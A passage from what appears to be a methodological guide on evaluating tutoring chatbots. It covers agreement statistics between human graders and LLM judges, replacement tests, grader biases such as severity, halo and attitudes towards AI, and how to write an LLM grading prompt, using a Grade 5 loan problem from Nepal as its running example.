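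When the goal is to rank chatbots, a grader's leniency doesn't matter if it is the same for all of them. The evaluator can therefore average each grader's grades for each chatbot and calculate a rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, between the two graders' averages. This requires a fair number of chatbots, since two random rankings of four have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. Rank correlation is less suitable for individual responses, because many of them will tie on a five-point scale.

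If the scores will be used with a pass mark, the evaluator should convert each grader's scores to pass or fail, calculate kappa on those verdicts, and report each grader's pass rate alongside it.

### Human agreement as the reference point

The usual reference point for an LLM judge is how well human graders agree with each other. If two teachers reach a kappa of only 0.39 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.35 with a teacher does nearly as well as a second teacher would, even though 0.35 sounds poor on its own.

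A judge's agreement with teachers has to be measured in the same way as the teachers' agreement with one another. Suppose three teachers and a judge each give the right verdict 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of responses, but the judge agrees with the teachers' majority verdict on 74 percent, because the majority is right more often than a single teacher. An evaluator who compared 74 with 68 would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than the teachers.

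The more often human graders disagree with each other, the better a poor LLM judge looks in comparison. When two teachers give a response opposite pass-or-fail verdicts, any third verdict must match one of them. On 100 such responses, the teachers' agreement with each other is 0 percent, but a coin flip would match each teacher about half the time.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found this pattern in real data. In one dataset, five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people's alpha was 0.70, and the alpha between their majority label and that of Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.72, so the model seemed to be at human level. The researchers then separated the items by how far the people had agreed:

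| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha between the two majorities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model did better than the people only on items where the people disagreed. The gap on the unanimous items somewhat overstates the model's weakness, because the five people's alpha on those items is 1.00 by definition, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed with them on some. Still, the model differed from all five people on 11 percent of these items, and on 20 percent in a similar dataset. Those answers are probably mistakes, and the overall alpha doesn't show them. An evaluator with three teachers can check for the same problem by reporting the judge's agreement separately for responses on which the teachers were unanimous.

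Elangovan and colleagues also object to any use of measures like alpha for LLM judges. Such measures assume that graders are interchangeable and that their errors are mostly random, but a model tends to repeat the same error. These measures were designed to detect noise and can miss bias.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a grader

None of these measures says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the question with a more practical one: would the judge represent the group of graders about as well as one of its own members does? The test has six steps:

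1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 responses, and the judge grades them too.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside, say Teacher A, and measures how close the judge's grade for each response is to the grades of the remaining teachers. For pass-or-fail marks, this is the share of those teachers who gave the same mark.
3. The evaluator does the same for Teacher A's grade, then counts how often the judge was at least as close as Teacher A and how often Teacher A was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
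4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is greater than Teacher A's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for each of the other teachers and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge's winning rate is the share of teachers it beats. It passes at 0.5 or more, which with three teachers means beating two.

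Suppose that on 100 responses the judge is closer than Teacher A on 12, Teacher A is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.82 for the judge and 0.88 for Teacher A. The judge wins comfortably with a margin of 0.2, even though Teacher A was closer more often, but does not win with a margin of 0.1. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough given what it costs, and the evaluator has to justify the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

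The test also has a prevalence problem, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. When the judge that passes everything is compared with a teacher who fails 9 responses in 100, the teacher can be closer only on those 9. The gap between their shares is therefore at most 0.09, and the judge wins because this is well inside the margin of 0.2 for experts. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to responses with rarer grades, and an evaluator grading clarity will usually need that version.

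Agreement needs to be tested separately for each quality being graded. When the researchers examined grades for machine-written summaries, most LLM judges passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used the test in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study of 116 French middle-school students who solved science problems with a chatbot. GPT-4o graded both the chatbot responses that the study's suggested prompts produced and the students' final answers. People graded a random tenth of the material for comparison, and GPT-4o beat every human grader on both tasks, a winning rate of 1.00. Adding its grades to the human ones raised alpha from 0.763 to 0.825 for the chatbot responses and from 0.740 to 0.752 for the students' answers. The second increase is too small to mean much, but the procedure is a good model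 because the researchers set the standard GPT-4o had to meet and tested it on a sample before using it to grade the rest.

Schools may find it hard to have the same three teachers grade every response in the sample. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people grade different responses, as long as each response has at least three human grades. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of responses with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if any drop in alpha is reliably smaller than 10 percent of the human disagreement. If the teachers' alpha is 0.60, for example, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panels' alpha must stay above 0.56.

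With a standard prompt, LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, but on some datasets no model passed, so even a strong model needs testing on the task at hand. About 100 responses are often enough for this test.

Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can begin to pass when human agreement falls below 0.1. The human graders of the chatbot on American education reports would fall short of that 0.2 minimum, since their alpha for correctness was 0.12. No test of this kind can detect an error that the human graders and the judge share, such as overrating formal prose.

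### Responses with more than one defensible grade

Graders sometimes disagree without either being wrong. "Ten percent of 50,000 is 5,000" may be clear enough for one Grade 5 class but not for another, and a teacher who has to choose between pass and fail might think either is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing a choice in such cases can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong LLM judge.

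Suppose 20 of 100 responses could reasonably pass or fail, and the teachers, when forced to choose, pass all 20. Judge X matches the teachers on 78 of the other 80 responses but fails the 20 borderline ones. Judge Y matches them on only 72 of the 80 but passes the borderline ones. On forced choices, X agrees with the teachers 78 percent of the time and Y 92 percent. If the teachers could mark every grade they found reasonable, and matching any of those grades counted as agreement, X would score 98 percent and Y would stay at 92. Y makes eight real mistakes to X's two, and it scores higher on forced choices only because it passes borderline responses, as the teachers do.

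Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial models on 11 rating tasks. When raters were forced to choose one answer, as is usual, the judges selected performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected when raters could give several answers. The problem can't be detected from the forced choices alone, because a pass from a teacher who is certain looks the same as a pass from one who is undecided between pass and fail.

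Adding a "could be either" option is a simple remedy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported simulations in which one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The evaluator must still decide how to count the borderline responses. Judge X's pass rate would be about 20 percentage points lower than the teachers', which would matter to a school with a pass mark. If the doubt comes from a vague criterion, the evaluator can clarify it in the rubric. If it comes from a real difference between classes, the evaluator can report two pass rates, one with the borderline responses counted as passes and one with them counted as failures.

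### How many responses to grade twice

Agreement figures from small samples are very uncertain. The table gives approximate 95 percent confidence intervals for the two examples in which the teachers agreed on 90 percent of responses:

| Responses graded by both | Percent agreement (0.90) | Kappa, 91% passes (0.39) | Kappa, 50% passes (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79 to 0.96 | −0.04 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
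| 200 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.61 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

With 50 responses, most of them passes, the data are consistent with both chance-level agreement and very good agreement. Increasing the sample to 200 halves the width of the interval, but it remains wide because only 28 responses received a fail from either teacher. An evaluator can narrow it by adding responses that are likely to fail, perhaps from a weaker chatbot. The resulting kappa applies to the enriched sample, not to the chatbot's ordinary responses, so it is not comparable with a kappa from a random sample.

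A report on agreement should state, for each criterion:

- who the graders were, how they were trained and whether they worked independently;
- how many responses more than one person graded, and how the evaluator chose them;
- the full table of grades, or at least each grader's pass rate or average score;
- percent agreement and a chance-corrected measure, with its version or weights and a confidence interval;
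- agreement between people and between each person and the judge, on the same responses;
- the rule for borderline responses and for those to which the criterion does not apply;
- the margin and the winning rate, if the evaluator ran a replacement test.

A report on the two teachers can give most of this information in a few lines: "Two Grade 5 teachers independently graded 200 randomly chosen responses for clarity. Each passed 182. They agreed on 172 passes and 8 fails and disagreed on 20 responses (agreement 0.90; Cohen's kappa 0.39, 95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.61)."

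## Running a panel of human graders, and the errors they make

The two teachers' kappa of 0.39 depends on who they were and the conditions they graded under. A different pair, or the same pair shown the chatbots' names, might have agreed more or less, and might have passed more or fewer responses. Good panel design can turn some biases into noise and make others measurable, though graders will still make errors.

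### Choosing the graders

Nobody is equally good at grading every quality, so a panel usually needs several kinds of people.

| Grader | Best used for | Should see | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising teacher | Clarity, fit to the syllabus | Question, dialogue, response, list of terms taught so far | How classes unlike their own would cope |
| Subject expert | Correctness, method | The same, plus the textbook's method | Steps that are hard for a beginner |
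| Local resident | Local relevance | Question, response, the students' grade and district | Errors in the subject; what is familiar elsewhere |
| Student at that grade | Whether the response can be followed | Question and response, then a new problem to solve | Errors in the response |

Students are poor judges of whether a response is correct. In *Large Language Models for Education*, Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025) tested ChemTAsk, a chatbot that answered questions in a graduate course on biological chemistry. The students generally thought its answers were correct, but graders later found errors in some. Younger students, such as ten-year-olds, would presumably miss more errors than these graduate students did.

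A subject expert will catch more of the errors but may overrate clarity. Someone who has used I = Prt for twenty years fills in the steps missing from the dense response to the loan problem without noticing that it skipped them. To check for this, the evaluator can show a few Grade 5 students the responses that the expert passed on clarity and ask them to redo the calculation with a different loan. If many of them can't, the expert's clarity grades are too high. The evaluator can then have the expert apply the separate checks for vocabulary and order of steps, or leave the grading of clarity to teachers and students.

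Local relevance has a similar problem, because a person who knows one district well may be wrong about another. A teacher from the Terai might pass an example about transplanting rice that means little to a child in a high mountain village. The language used in class also varies. *Curriculum-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Bilingual Tutoring* (2026), a paper on Tanzanian secondary schools, notes that English is the official language of teaching there but that classes mix it with Swahili to explain difficult ideas. A grader used to English-only lessons might fail a mixed response that would have helped the student. Each grader should judge only for their own district, and the evaluator can have people from at least two regions grade the same responses and compare pass rates by region. If graders from one region keep failing responses that graders from the other pass, averaging their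 grades would hide a real difference between students.

### Training, grading and settling disputes

*A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, by Shin, Li and colleagues, describes a procedure that other evaluators could copy. Two experts graded 249 responses that a programming tutor gave students on a C++ course. They first read the task, the rubric and a set of benchmark examples, and trained together on applying the rules. Both then graded the same 20 randomly chosen responses and met to discuss their disagreements. They settled the disputed training cases by consensus and added them to the benchmark set, which they kept at hand while grading. Each expert graded all 249 responses independently, and they met halfway through to check that they were still applying the same rules.

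Independent grading means neither grader sees the other's marks or an LLM judge's. An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers suggests how much a visible mark can matter. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work stated which of its five answers were right. In one version four were right, so the fair mark was 8. When the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so part of that gap may be ordinary inaccuracy, but the marks clustered around the suggestion.

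Graders should not know which system wrote a response. Even after the chatbot's name and stock greetings are removed, its style can reveal the source. Perez and colleagues hid whether ChemTAsk or a teaching assistant had written each answer, but ChemTAsk used so much Markdown (code for headings, bullet points and bold type) that graders could probably tell. An evaluator can ask graders at the end to guess which system wrote each response. If they guess no better than chance, hiding the source probably worked.

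The chatbots' responses should be mixed together and put in a new random order for each grader. Otherwise, graders will be most tired when they grade the chatbot whose responses come last.

When two graders disagree, they can discuss the response or ask a third person to decide. The evaluator should record the settled grade in a new column and keep both originals. If the settled grade replaces them, the two graders appear to agree perfectly, and nobody can later find out that one was lenient. Shin and colleagues analysed the original grades for this reason. Acharya and colleagues' account of the Nepal study leaves out most of these details, which makes its human grades harder to assess.

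### Severe and lenient graders

Graders may be severe or lenient because of what they expect students to know. One may think a Grade 5 student should know what a percentage is, while another expects the response to explain it. Suppose two chatbots are equally clear, and a severe grader would pass 80 percent of the responses from either one, while a lenient grader would pass 95 percent. If each grader grades a different chatbot, the chatbots' pass rates will differ by 15 percentage points because of the graders alone.

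| Arrangement | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe grader takes A, lenient grader takes B | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Both graders take both | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |

If each person grades only one chatbot, the difference in their severity creates a false gap of 15 points, and grading more responses would not remove it. When both people grade both chatbots, the severe grader lowers both chatbots' scores equally. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can give each person a random half of each chatbot's responses, which also removes the bias but leaves more noise.

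Neither arrangement shows that 87.5 percent is the right pass rate. A panel of two severe graders would have reported 80 percent for both chatbots. If the pass rate has to meet a minimum, the evaluator needs shared examples that define what counts as a pass.

The test for severity is to compare the graders' pass rates on the same responses. With many graders who each see only part of the sample, a statistical model can make the comparison. The many-facet Rasch model, an extension of a model by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, treats each grade as the result of several influences, or facets:

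ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b − s

Here p is the probability that a grader passes a response on a criterion, θ is the quality of the response, b is the difficulty of the criterion and s is the severity of the grader. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a pass. Fitting the model to all the grades together gives estimates of θ, b and s, and the estimate of θ is a quality score adjusted for the severity of the response's graders.

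In the example, the lenient grader's odds of passing a typical response are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the severe grader's are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 4.75, and its natural logarithm is 1.56, so the two severities differ by 1.56 units. If they average zero, they are +0.78 and −0.78. If the lenient grader would pass a worse response half the time, the severe grader's odds of passing it are 1 to 4.75, a probability of about 17 percent. The graders are 15 points apart on the typical response but 33 points apart on the worse one, so adding 15 points to the severe grader's scores would not correct them.

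The model works only if the graders overlap in the responses they grade. If the severe grader sees only chatbot A and the lenient grader sees only chatbot B, the model can't separate a difference in chatbot quality from the difference in leniency. It can separate them if everyone grades a common set of responses, or if a chain of overlaps connects all the graders.

Shin and colleagues used a version that also accounts for how much information the student supplied. Their two experts' severities were −0.036 and +0.036, a difference that would change the pass rate by at most about 2 percentage points. This is a good result for the training, but a single severity figure per grader can hide differences between criteria. For locating the student's mistake, the first expert passed 54 percent of responses and the second passed 48 percent. For the correctness of the suggested next step, the first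 passed 83 percent and the second 87 percent, which partly cancelled out the first difference. An evaluator who plans to report each criterion separately should also estimate severity separately for each one.

The difficulty estimates in the same study are harder to accept because they conflict with the raw pass rates. The experts passed about 52 percent of responses for identifying the mistake and 40 percent for providing guidance, but in the fitted model, identifying the mistake is much harder. Under that model, a typical response has only about a 22 percent chance of passing for identifying the mistake, even when the student supplied enough information. Both experts graded every response, so grader severity cannot explain the mismatch. Anyone relying on fitted values should first compare them with the raw pass rates.

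### Halo

A grader who dislikes one thing about a response may mark it down for everything else. This is the halo effect, and it probably happens because graders form an overall impression first and then fill in the separate scores to match.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a response's irrelevance affects how graders judge its other qualities. Crowdworkers checked language models' responses for ten kinds of error. Some of the responses were distractors, which the same model had written for a different request. Being off topic doesn't make a response less factual, and the crowdworkers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They marked the distractors as irrelevant, but also as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions.

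For the loan problem, an evaluator could include two copies of the plain response, one correct and one that miscounts the hundreds. The copies should go to different graders, or to the same grader far apart. If the miscounted copy gets lower clarity grades, the arithmetic error is affecting those grades. A pair that differs only in currency, rupees or dollars, would test whether local relevance also affects clarity grades.

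Graders can reduce the effect by grading every response on one criterion before starting the next. Having different people grade correctness and clarity should work better, but it requires a larger panel. Hosking and colleagues suggest giving graders precise instructions, several examples and training, though they expect these to help only partly.

### Central tendency, drift and fatigue

Some graders avoid the ends of a scale, perhaps because a 3 out of 5 is easier to defend than a 1. This is called central tendency, and it makes chatbots look more alike than they are. If a grader moves every score halfway towards 3, a response that deserves a 1 gets a 2 and one that deserves a 5 gets a 4, so a four-point difference shrinks to two.

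The first check is to chart each grader's scores. Scores bunched at one point may mean that the grader avoided the rest of the scale or that the texts really were alike. In the summaries that Calderon and colleagues used for their replacement test, for example, human graders gave the top score to 89 percent of summaries for consistency and 88 percent for fluency, but to only 25 percent for coherence. The evaluator can test whether a grader is avoiding low scores by adding a few responses of known quality, including some very bad ones. If the very bad ones don't get very low scores, it may help to provide an example response for each point on the scale or to replace the scale with pass-or-fail checks.

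Drift is a gradual change in a grader's standard. A teacher who reads fifty dense responses in a row may begin to find the fifty-first readable. Fatigue makes a grader read less closely and miss errors. Suppose a teacher passes 90 percent of responses on the first day and 80 percent on the second, though their quality hasn't changed. If the teacher grades all of chatbot A's responses on the first day and all of chatbot B's on the second, A will appear 10 percentage points better. Grading the responses in random order makes the change affect both chatbots about equally.

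Random order protects the comparison, but drift and fatigue can still distort individual grades. To detect drift, the evaluator can repeat some early responses near the end and check whether the second grades are consistently higher or lower than the first. Differences in both directions suggest noise, possibly from fatigue, which shorter sessions can reduce. A halfway meeting like the one Shin and colleagues held can limit drift by letting graders review the benchmark examples before their standards have moved far.

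### Length, polish and a confident tone

Long, well-presented responses look carefully written and take effort to check. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of how people evaluate LLM answers, evaluators graded over three rounds and tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, even when the references were of doubtful credibility or relevance. They also missed contradictions and factual errors because the answers were so dense.

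*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Chen and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure such biases in both kinds of grader. The researchers altered one answer in each pair, for example by adding fake references, richer formatting or a factual error, and measured how often this changed which answer the graders preferred. A preference for fake references is called authority bias, and a preference for attractive formatting is called beauty bias. Both people and LLM judges were vulnerable, to different degrees. The comparison between them is dated because it used models of that time, but the method is still useful.

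*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people prefer answers with more diverse citations, and that LLM judges do so more strongly, by 5 to 8 percentage points in win rate for four judges. Unlike a preference for fake references, this one may be partly justified, because a research answer that draws on several sources can be better.

Perez and colleagues suspected beauty and authority bias in their own panel. Fourteen graders trained in biological chemistry scored ChemTAsk's and teaching assistants' answers to 50 student questions, with three graders for each answer. ChemTAsk scored higher than the assistants on five-point scales for understanding the question (4.5 against 4.2) and correctness (4.7 against 4.5). The graders agreed less about ChemTAsk's answers than about the assistants'. Perez and colleagues suggest that the organised, authoritative appearance of ChemTAsk's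 answers may have raised some scores, while distrust of AI may have lowered others.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The higher scores may also partly explain the lower agreement, since alpha falls when nearly all grades are the same. A better test would give the teaching assistants' answers the same formatting as ChemTAsk's and have new graders score both versions.

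Graders do not always prefer longer responses. In Shin and colleagues' study, longer responses had somewhat lower quality scores, with correlations of about −0.2, and −0.3 for providing guidance. The experts may not have rewarded length because they were checking for specific things, such as whether the response located the mistake, and extra text did not help a response pass. The tutor may also have written more when it had not understood the problem.

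Presentation is part of clarity, so an evaluator should not always remove formatting. Numbered steps, for example, might help the student with the loan. Graders can score correctness from plain text, which has everything they need for that. To score clarity, they can view the response as the student would and use a rubric to judge how the layout affects the student.

Tone can also mislead graders. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to respond either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and either in simple language or with long words and technical terms. They checked a sample of the responses themselves and compared their results with crowdworkers' grades. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, but missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers may have made errors too, but they checked both tones the same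 way.

Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed and 0.53 with how complex its language seemed. Better responses may sound more assertive, so the correlations alone don't prove bias. The correlation with complexity is still a concern when grading for a Grade 5 class, because an adult who associates technical language with quality may prefer a dense response to a plain one unless the rubric specifies the reader.

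An evaluator can test whether a confident tone sways graders by planting the same mistake in a confident response and a hesitant one, then counting how many graders catch it in each. The best protection is probably to give graders a worked solution, so they can check the calculation instead of relying on how sure the chatbot sounds.

### Attitudes towards AI

Teachers may rate a response differently if they think a machine wrote it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 273 trainee teachers in Germany. Each trainee read one comment, written by an expert, a fellow student or GPT-4, on a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. The trainees guessed who had written the comment, rated it on scales from 1 to 10 and then revised the learning goal.

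The trainees recognised the LLM's comments 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Among the 85 trainees who read one of these comments, those who thought a fellow student had written it rated its usefulness 1.2 points higher than those who attributed it to an LLM. Those who thought an expert had written it rated it 1.0 point higher, although a difference of that size could be due to chance in a group this small.

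The trainees formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have concluded that a machine wrote a comment because they found it unhelpful. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025) that avoids this problem by attaching labels at random to messages that were all written by AI. Teachers rated the AI-labelled messages as less credible, useful and fair, which shows that the label alone can lower a grade, and 73 percent preferred the message labelled as a teacher's. Telling them how an LLM produces its output did not change their ratings. *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* uses an experiment with false labels to explore one possible reason for the label's effect, which is that people see more personal effort behind feedback that seems to come from a person.

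The number of suggestions the trainees adopted, however, depended on the quality of the comment, as trained raters had coded it. It showed no clear relation to who the trainees thought had written the comment or how highly they had rated it.

An AI label can also make people less critical. Glessmer (2026), summarising *Can students judge like experts?* by Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), reports that students recognised poor feedback from people but were less critical when it came from AI, and judged it by how credible they thought AI was. Similarly, the Greek teachers gave marks further from the fair one when the unfairly low mark of 5 was attributed to an algorithm rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues estimate the increase in this gap at 0.30 points, or 22 percent, though the simple difference in averages was 0.20. The label made no reliable difference when the suggested mark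 was too generous. Yet the teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague in both cases.

People may distrust AI as the author of advice to a student yet defer to it as a strict marker, so these results don't show a simple bias for or against AI. An evaluator can test for both tendencies by giving the same good and poor responses to different graders under different labels. A lower average score under the AI label indicates prejudice against AI, and a smaller difference between the scores of good and poor responses under that label indicates that graders are reading less critically. *Quality counts?* (2026) used this kind of design with students, varying both the label and the quality of the feedback.

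In the real grading, the evaluator should not label responses as human or AI. Graders' attitudes towards AI matter most when they compare chatbots with human tutors. If graders know that every response comes from a chatbot, their prejudice raises or lowers all the scores and may not change the ranking, though it could still favour a chatbot that writes more like a person.

### Graders who secretly use a language model

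A grader can paste the rubric and a response into a chatbot and copy the grade it returns. For an evaluator who wants to know whether an LLM judge agrees with people, this is worse than careless grading, because the evaluator is then partly comparing the judge with a language model. Suppose a teacher's own grades would match the judge's 70 percent of the time, but the teacher copies a fifth of them from the model the judge uses. If the copied grades all match, measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76 percent, which overstates how often the judge agrees with the teacher.

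It is unclear how often graders do this, but researchers have noticed it in related work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowdworkers for written answers. Of these 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model, and others may have missed them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

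The most common warning signs were a style typical of AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. Pass-or-fail marks have no writing style, so someone checking a panel of graders has fewer signs to look for. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for such cases that compares graders with one another after accounting for the LLM's grades.

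Suppose an LLM judge passes 100 responses, and teachers A and B each fail 10 of them. If their fails were unrelated, they would have one in common on average (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). If both read the responses and noticed the same faults, they might have six in common. If B copied the judge's grades and changed a few at random to avoid suspicion, the overlap would stay near one. A low overlap can also mean that B is careless or understands the criterion differently, so it is a reason to review B's grades but doesn't prove copying. This method also requires grades from the model B is likely to have used.

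It is hard to judge how well prevention works. Researchers in the survey commonly used warnings, attention checks and blocks on copying and pasting, but Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may give people the idea and that determined workers can get around a block. A small panel of teachers grading in a supervised session is safer, though it costs more. Remote graders can add a short note to each fail, quoting the words they objected to. A chatbot can write that note too, but the evaluator can ask the grader about it at the next meeting.

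If an evaluator suspects a grader but cannot be sure, they can keep the grades in the data and flag them. They can then calculate the results with and without those grades to see whether they make a difference. This also avoids withholding a teacher's pay on suspicion alone.

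## Setting up a language model as grader

An evaluator who openly uses an LLM judge can choose what goes into the prompt, record it, and test whether a different prompt would work better. If a grader instead secretly copies marks from a chatbot, nobody else knows which model or prompt produced them.

### One grading call

A program fills in a template and sends it to the model, and each request with its reply is a call. To check whether the dense response to the loan problem uses only vocabulary that Grade 5 knows, the prompt might read:

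> You are grading one response from a chatbot that helps Grade 5 students in Nepal with mathematics. Grade only its vocabulary, and ignore correctness, length and layout. The class has learned these terms: add, subtract, multiply, divide, fraction, decimal, percent, simple interest. Pass the response if the class has learned every mathematical term and symbol in it, or if it explains each new one on first use. Fail it if any is new and unexplained. Write "Cannot tell" if you can't decide from the list. For example, "The principal, which is the amount she borrowed, is 50,000 rupees" passes because it explains "principal" on first use. "The ratio of interest to principal is constant" fails because "ratio" and "principal" are new and unexplained. The student asked how much interest her mother will pay on 50,000 rupees at 10 percent simple interest a year over two years. There was no earlier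 dialogue. The response to grade is: "Simple interest grows linearly on the principal, so I = Prt. With P = 50,000, r = 0.10 and t = 2, I = 10,000. Interest is proportional to principal, so a $500 car loan on the same terms would accrue $100." Quote each term or symbol that is not on the list and state whether the response explains it. Then write Pass, Fail or Cannot tell on the last line.

A good judge would reply that "linearly", "principal", "proportional" and the formula are neither on the list nor explained, and then write "Fail". The program stores the reason and reads the grade from the last line. The other two clarity checks, order of steps and load, would each have their own prompt. *FlexEval*, by Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues, provides an open-source tool that runs such prompts over single messages or whole dialogues.

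The prompt should state where the dialogue begins and ends. *LLM-As-A-Judge* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a tutoring dialogue that was cut off right after the student's final answer. The judge treated the cutoff as the tutor leaving the student alone and rated the tutor "Good" for it.

### Why the judge needs the syllabus

Without the list of terms, the judge would apply a generic idea of Grade 5 from its training text, which probably contains more about American schools than Nepali ones. The Common Core standards, which many American states use, introduce percentages in Grade 6. A judge that applied them would wrongly fail "ten percent of 50,000" as too advanced for a class in Nepal that has already covered percentages. More capable models may cover more syllabuses, but they still have no information about how far a particular class has got.

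Putting the syllabus in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, tested judges that were supposed to score answers against a supplied text. In one trick item, the question was about making insulin with bacteria, and the text was about a Czech political party's election committee. The correct response was that the text did not contain the answer. The judge, Gemma 3, gave 95 out of 100 to a response that explained insulin production from general knowledge.

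An evaluator can test for this by replacing the Grade 5 list with a Grade 3 list. If the judge passes just as many responses, it is probably not using the list.

### What to ask for in each call

Asking about each criterion in a separate call costs more than asking about all of them together, but the grades usually agree better with those of human graders. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. When GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions, its rank correlation with human graders was 0.46 with separate calls and 0.17 with a single call, in which it answered yes too often. The difference was much smaller for student essays, and the single call was sometimes slightly better.

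Separate calls also reduce halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models grade Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. Grading each competency in its own call roughly halved the median unexplained correlation between the grades, from 0.31 to 0.16.

Worked examples can help if they resemble the responses being graded. In Huynh and colleagues' study, adding three graded essays on the same topic, along with some context, raised GPT-4o's correlation with human grades for word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.51. For the instruction-following questions, where the examples came from other tasks, neither model clearly improved.

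A reference answer is useful for some criteria. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of GPT-4o's prompt and measured the correlation of its scores with human ones:

| Prompt contains | Reason, then score | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Criteria only | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reference answer only | 0.59 | 0.57 |
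| Neither | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference answer. A judge grading correctness should have both. A reference answer could do harm when the judge is grading clarity if the teacher wrote it in terms of the formula Prt.

Asking the judge for a reason made almost no difference when the criteria were clear, but it is still worth doing because a teacher who disagrees with a grade can see what the judge objected to. The judge should give the reason before the grade, since a model writes its reply in order and a reason written afterward cannot affect the grade. The stated reason may still not be the real cause of the grade, and Burleigh found that some reasons were vague or unsupported.

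A "cannot tell" option lets the judge avoid guessing when the prompt lacks the information it needs, and the evaluator can send those responses to a teacher. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) offered their judges a similar option and left the abstentions out of the accuracy figures. An evaluator who leaves them out should also report how many there were, because abstaining can raise a judge's accuracy without improving its grading. For example, a judge that would get 80 of 100 responses right might abstain on 20 hard ones, of which it would have got 10 right. Its accuracy on the rest would be 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent.

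### Repeated runs, extra judges and new versions

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different grades. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human scores, compared with 0.64 for one score with the randomness turned off. Part of the gain may come from averages that fall between whole numbers, which a single run could not give.

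Running a judge more times would not correct its consistent errors. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve judges gave reliable scores with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of four sets of American essays, even the best judge agreed less closely with the human scores than two trained raters agreed with each other. For pass-or-fail checks, an evaluator can have the judge grade a sample of responses three times and ask a teacher to review those whose grade changes.

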